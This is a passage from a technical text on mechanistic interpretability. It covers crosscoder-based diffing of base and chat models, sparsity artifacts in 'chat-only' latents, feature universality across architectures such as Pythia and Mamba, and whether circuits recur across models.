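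$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}} .$$

If a latent's base direction has length zero, the latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model. It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning created the feature. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

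which is 1 for a latent that appears only in the chat model, 0 for one that appears only in the base model, and 0.5 for one with equal lengths.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original sparsity penalty can produce "chat-only" latents for features that both models have. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

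One cause is the shrinkage described earlier. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda=0.8$. As in the single-latent case, the penalty reduces each model's contribution by $\lambda/2=0.4$. The chat contribution falls to 0.6 and the base contribution to 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the feature at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

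The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature into two latents, one for each model. If $z$ and both decoder lengths are 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of $2\lambda$. Two separate latents have a penalty of $\lambda$ each, so the total is the same. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with one latent exclusive to each model and the two directions identical.

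To detect such cases, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\,\mathbb E\,\|\beta z_j d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}\|_2^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}} .$$

A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4. Fitting the latent separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error distinguishes shrinkage from splitting. Shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the error, whereas with splitting, other latents have already reconstructed it.

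Training with BatchTopK fixes this by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising their lengths. Nothing then pushes a useful base direction towards zero, and a split feature uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one. On Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, with an L0 of 100 for both methods, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Many of these BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, and others responded to particular reasons for refusing a request.

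Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added chat latents to the base model's activation, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. They split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 highest-$\Delta$ latents into two halves by $\Delta$. At the start of a response, adding the higher half reduced this distance by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by $\Delta$ did not predict their effect.

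Adding all the latents closed the same share of the gap with either method, 78% at the start of a response and 59% over whole responses. BatchTopK therefore gave more accurate labels without capturing more of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of that difference as the latents did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old feature that now activates on different text.

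*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to activate more often and mix more meanings than other latents. Such a latent needs further checks before anyone treats it as a real difference between models.

### Matching latents between separately trained models

A base model and its chat version start from the same weights, so their activation spaces largely line up. Separately trained models have no common coordinates. If one model's activations are $h$, another model with suitably adjusted weights could store the same information as $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and behave identically. A feature along $f$ in the first model would lie along $Qf$ in the second. The cosine similarity between $f$ and $Qf$ depends on the arbitrary choice of $Q$, so it could be 0 even though the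 feature is the same. When the models have different widths, such as 512 and 768 dimensions, the inner product isn't defined.

Researchers therefore run both models on the same text and compare when latents are active. Each latent gives a list of values, one per token, and the correlation between two lists is

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[(z_i-\mu_i)(z'_j-\mu'_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each latent's mean and standard deviation. Suppose latent A in one model responds to European capitals, and the other model has three candidates for a match:

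| | She | left | Paris | for | Rome | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.92 |
| B2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.51 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

The deviations from the mean are $(-1,-1,3,-1,0)$ for A and $(-2,-2,4,-2,2)$ for B1. Their products add up to 18, and dividing by $\sqrt{12\times32}$ gives a correlation of 0.92. B1's larger values don't affect the result because correlation ignores scale. B3 is active on the same tokens as A but is more active on Rome than on Paris, so its correlation with A is only 0.25. Two features can therefore share a meaning and still have a low correlation. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

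### How much do language models share?

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens. They then repeated the comparison within the Pythia architecture to see how much of the mismatch came from causes other than the difference in architecture.

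| Pythia latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average similarity by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed did. Mamba had a slight advantage because it has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many latents to match against. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match appeared even when only the dictionaries changed, which suggests that unstable dictionaries limit this comparison more than differences between the models do. Unlike the latents, neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

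More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent, but latents with correlations close to 1 typically responded to a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Networks with random weights also produce latents for particular words, so these matches may come from the shared text rather than from anything the models learned. Latents for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two latents, like A and B3, responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

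Two models could also share the arrangement of their features, for example by both placing "anger" close to "rage". In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents across models by correlation, then compared the two sets of decoder directions with two measures that ignore rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether the distances $\|d_i-d_j\|$ between latents in one model fall in a similar order to the distances between their partners in the other. SVCCA keeps the main directions of each set, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two models, and averages those correlations.

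For middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 when the latents were paired at random. Both are far above chance, but SVCCA is the more lenient measure because a linear combination can stretch or squash the space. The lower RSA score suggests that the distances between latents agree only loosely.

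These scores also describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of pairs. Some groups of related latents were especially similar, such as those for emotions in two Pythia models (0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs). But the similarity between latents for countries in two Gemma models did not differ significantly from chance. Similar activity also didn't guarantee similar geometry. A set of pairs could have an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

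Another way to deal with the missing coordinates is to learn a map between the models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted an affine map from one model's residual stream to another's, $h_B\approx Ah_A+c$. The map sends a decoder direction $d_i$ to $Ad_i$, so a small model's dictionary can be used to initialize a larger model's. This reduced training compute by up to 50%. This saving is good evidence that the two spaces are similar, but dictionaries trained this way can't provide independent evidence of shared latents, because a common initialization alone can make them agree.

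### One dictionary for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* extends the shared code of a crosscoder to models with different architectures. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder $E^{(i)}$ and decoder $D^{(i)}$, but used the same 6,144 latents for all of them. At each training step, the method chooses one model at random, encodes its activations $H^{(i)}$, and tries to reconstruct every model's activations from that code:

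$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j}\big\|H^{(j)}-D^{(j)}E^{(i)}(H^{(i)})\big\|_F .$$

A latent useful to only one model does little to reduce this loss, so training favours shared latents. The team used three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). Codes from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others.

The team measured how shared a latent is by the entropy of its activity across the models, scaled so that equal activity in all three gives 1. A latent equally active in two models and inactive in the third has an entropy of $\ln2/\ln3$, or about 0.63. More than 1,000 latents were close to 1, and another group clustered around 0.6. High entropy is weak evidence by itself, because a latent could be active equally often in each model but on different images. Only 27 to 34% of activations occurred at the same place in the same image across all three models.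 For the roughly 100 most important latents, the share was 50 to 80%.

The team concluded that the most important concepts are also the most universal. The way they measured importance and universality may explain part of this relationship, since a frequently active latent has more chances to coincide and also tends to score higher on the team's measure of importance.

Only 23 to 38% of the universal latents had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a latent in a dictionary trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But ordinary dictionaries also differ between seeds, so showing this would require comparing against several separate dictionaries for each model. Few latents are active in only one model. Several of those specific to DINOv2 respond to perspective lines and tilted scenes, which fits its training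 on different views of the same image.

Researchers have also used crosscoders to look for differences between unrelated language models. Anthropic describes a latent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that controls assertions of American superiority, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Neither latent had an equivalent in the model used for comparison. The method doesn't show whether developers intended these behaviours or the models learned them from their training data.

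### Do circuits recur?

Even if two models share features, they may connect them differently. The clearest evidence that a circuit can recur across models comes from a simple pattern-completion task and doesn't depend on a dictionary. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and then A again, language models tend to predict B. Transformers do this with two attention heads. One records at B which token came before it, and the other uses that record to find B when A reappears.

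Wang and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Mamba by replacing parts of its computation with values from a text in which B was different:

1. Replacing the running state at layer 17 reduced the prediction of B more than replacing it at any other layer.
2. Most of this effect came from what the layer added to the state at the token after B.
3. At that token, a local operation that mixes neighbouring tokens had combined information about A and B.

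Mamba therefore also stores the pair and retrieves B when A returns, but it writes the pair into its state one token later than expected. The team doesn't know why. The algorithm is the same although the components and token positions differ, so comparing circuit diagrams node by node would not have revealed the similarity.

The broadest evidence for attribution graphs is a 2025 survey by researchers from five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several groups rebuilt Anthropic's method and applied it to GPT-2 and small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. Llama's neuron circuits for the Dallas question also match Anthropic's graph, which supports the view that circuits recur across models. The behaviours studied in small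 models were often simpler than those studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the more elaborate circuits remain largely untested in other models.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4B, which processes images as well as text. The researchers report that latents combining visual and verbal meanings appear only in higher layers. However, people identified the circuits by hand, and the team ran its interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, then judged the results qualitatively. The study shows that the method can run on another kind of model, but it is weaker evidence about how the original Gemma works.

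Goodfire's study of the "greater than" circuit used the same model as the earlier neuron-based study, but analyzed it with a cross-layer transcoder. Besides the latents for larger years described above, the transcoder had several with no clear equivalent in the earlier study. One promoted even numbers after an odd starting year, and was also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". Another ranked 14th of 137 in influence, even though it promoted small numbers, which works against the task.

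### How much of the difference is due to the dictionary?

The Goodfire comparison doesn't settle this question because the two studies differed in more than their dictionaries. The earlier study combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire selected latents from a single prompt. Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might remove distracting latents and give a cleaner circuit. The transcoder was also trained on only 100 million tokens, far fewer than most of the dictionaries discussed earlier.

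The survey reports that error nodes were often so common that researchers couldn't trace the important paths. The choice of dictionary matters here. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders gave higher replacement scores than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters. Adding a linear skip connection to per-layer transcoders reduced reconstruction error but not the share of influence passing through error nodes, possibly because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Fine-tuning a set of transcoders on the original model's output brought their predictions closer to that model's, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

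Other failures would remain even if reconstruction error were low. Researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the training objective preserves information but not geometry. Each graph also traces a single calculation, such as 57 + 39, so it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

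### What would make findings more general?

Comparisons between models most need dictionaries trained with several seeds, because differences between dictionaries for the same Pythia model already accounted for most of the mismatch with Mamba. These comparisons should report how well dictionaries match within each model as well as between models. They could also include only latents that recur across seeds, since a latent found in only one run is a poor candidate for a universal feature.

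The dictionaries being compared should also have the same width, sparsity, training method and data. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B using public dictionaries, one with 65,536 latents and a Gated encoder, the other with 32,768 latents and a JumpReLU encoder. Only 7% of pairs survived filtering, with an SVCCA score of 0.3, but because the dictionaries differed, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models. Minder and colleagues matched L0 and compared equal numbers of latents, so they could more confidently attribute the false differences they found to the sparsity penalty.

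Random pairings are a useful but weak control. A stronger control would match a trained model's latents with those of a network with random weights, which would show how many matches come from the text alone. Dictionaries with random parts can also score well on interpretability tests, so a shared description is not enough to establish a match either.

Comparisons should cover groups of latents as well as single ones. In Li's experiment, combinations of latents recovered much more of another run's graph than one-to-one matches did. Two models could similarly divide the same subspace into different latents. Lan and colleagues' measures compare groups, but only after pairing individual latents, so they can miss a feature that one model represents with one latent and another with three.

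A shared feature should also have similar effects in both models. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from showing that information is present to explaining the network's computation. Correlated activity alone can't support the strongest claims, which require interventions. Researchers could remove a matched latent or subspace in each model and compare the changes in next-token probabilities. If the models use the same tokens, these changes can be compared directly, even though the models' activations can't.

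For circuits, the best test is a prediction made before tracing the second model. For example, the mistakes researchers predicted from the weight-sparse model's bracket-counting circuit also appeared in ordinary models. Many published graphs are too narrow to support such predictions because they include latents, like some of Goodfire's, that apply only to prompts close to the original. Combining graphs from many prompts, as the survey proposes, would give researchers a hypothesis about the whole task that they could test on other years and other models.

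The prediction should also specify what will recur. On the pattern-completion task, transformers and Mamba both retrieve whatever followed A last time. But a prediction that an attention head stores the pair at B would fail for Mamba, which has no attention heads and stores the pair one token later.
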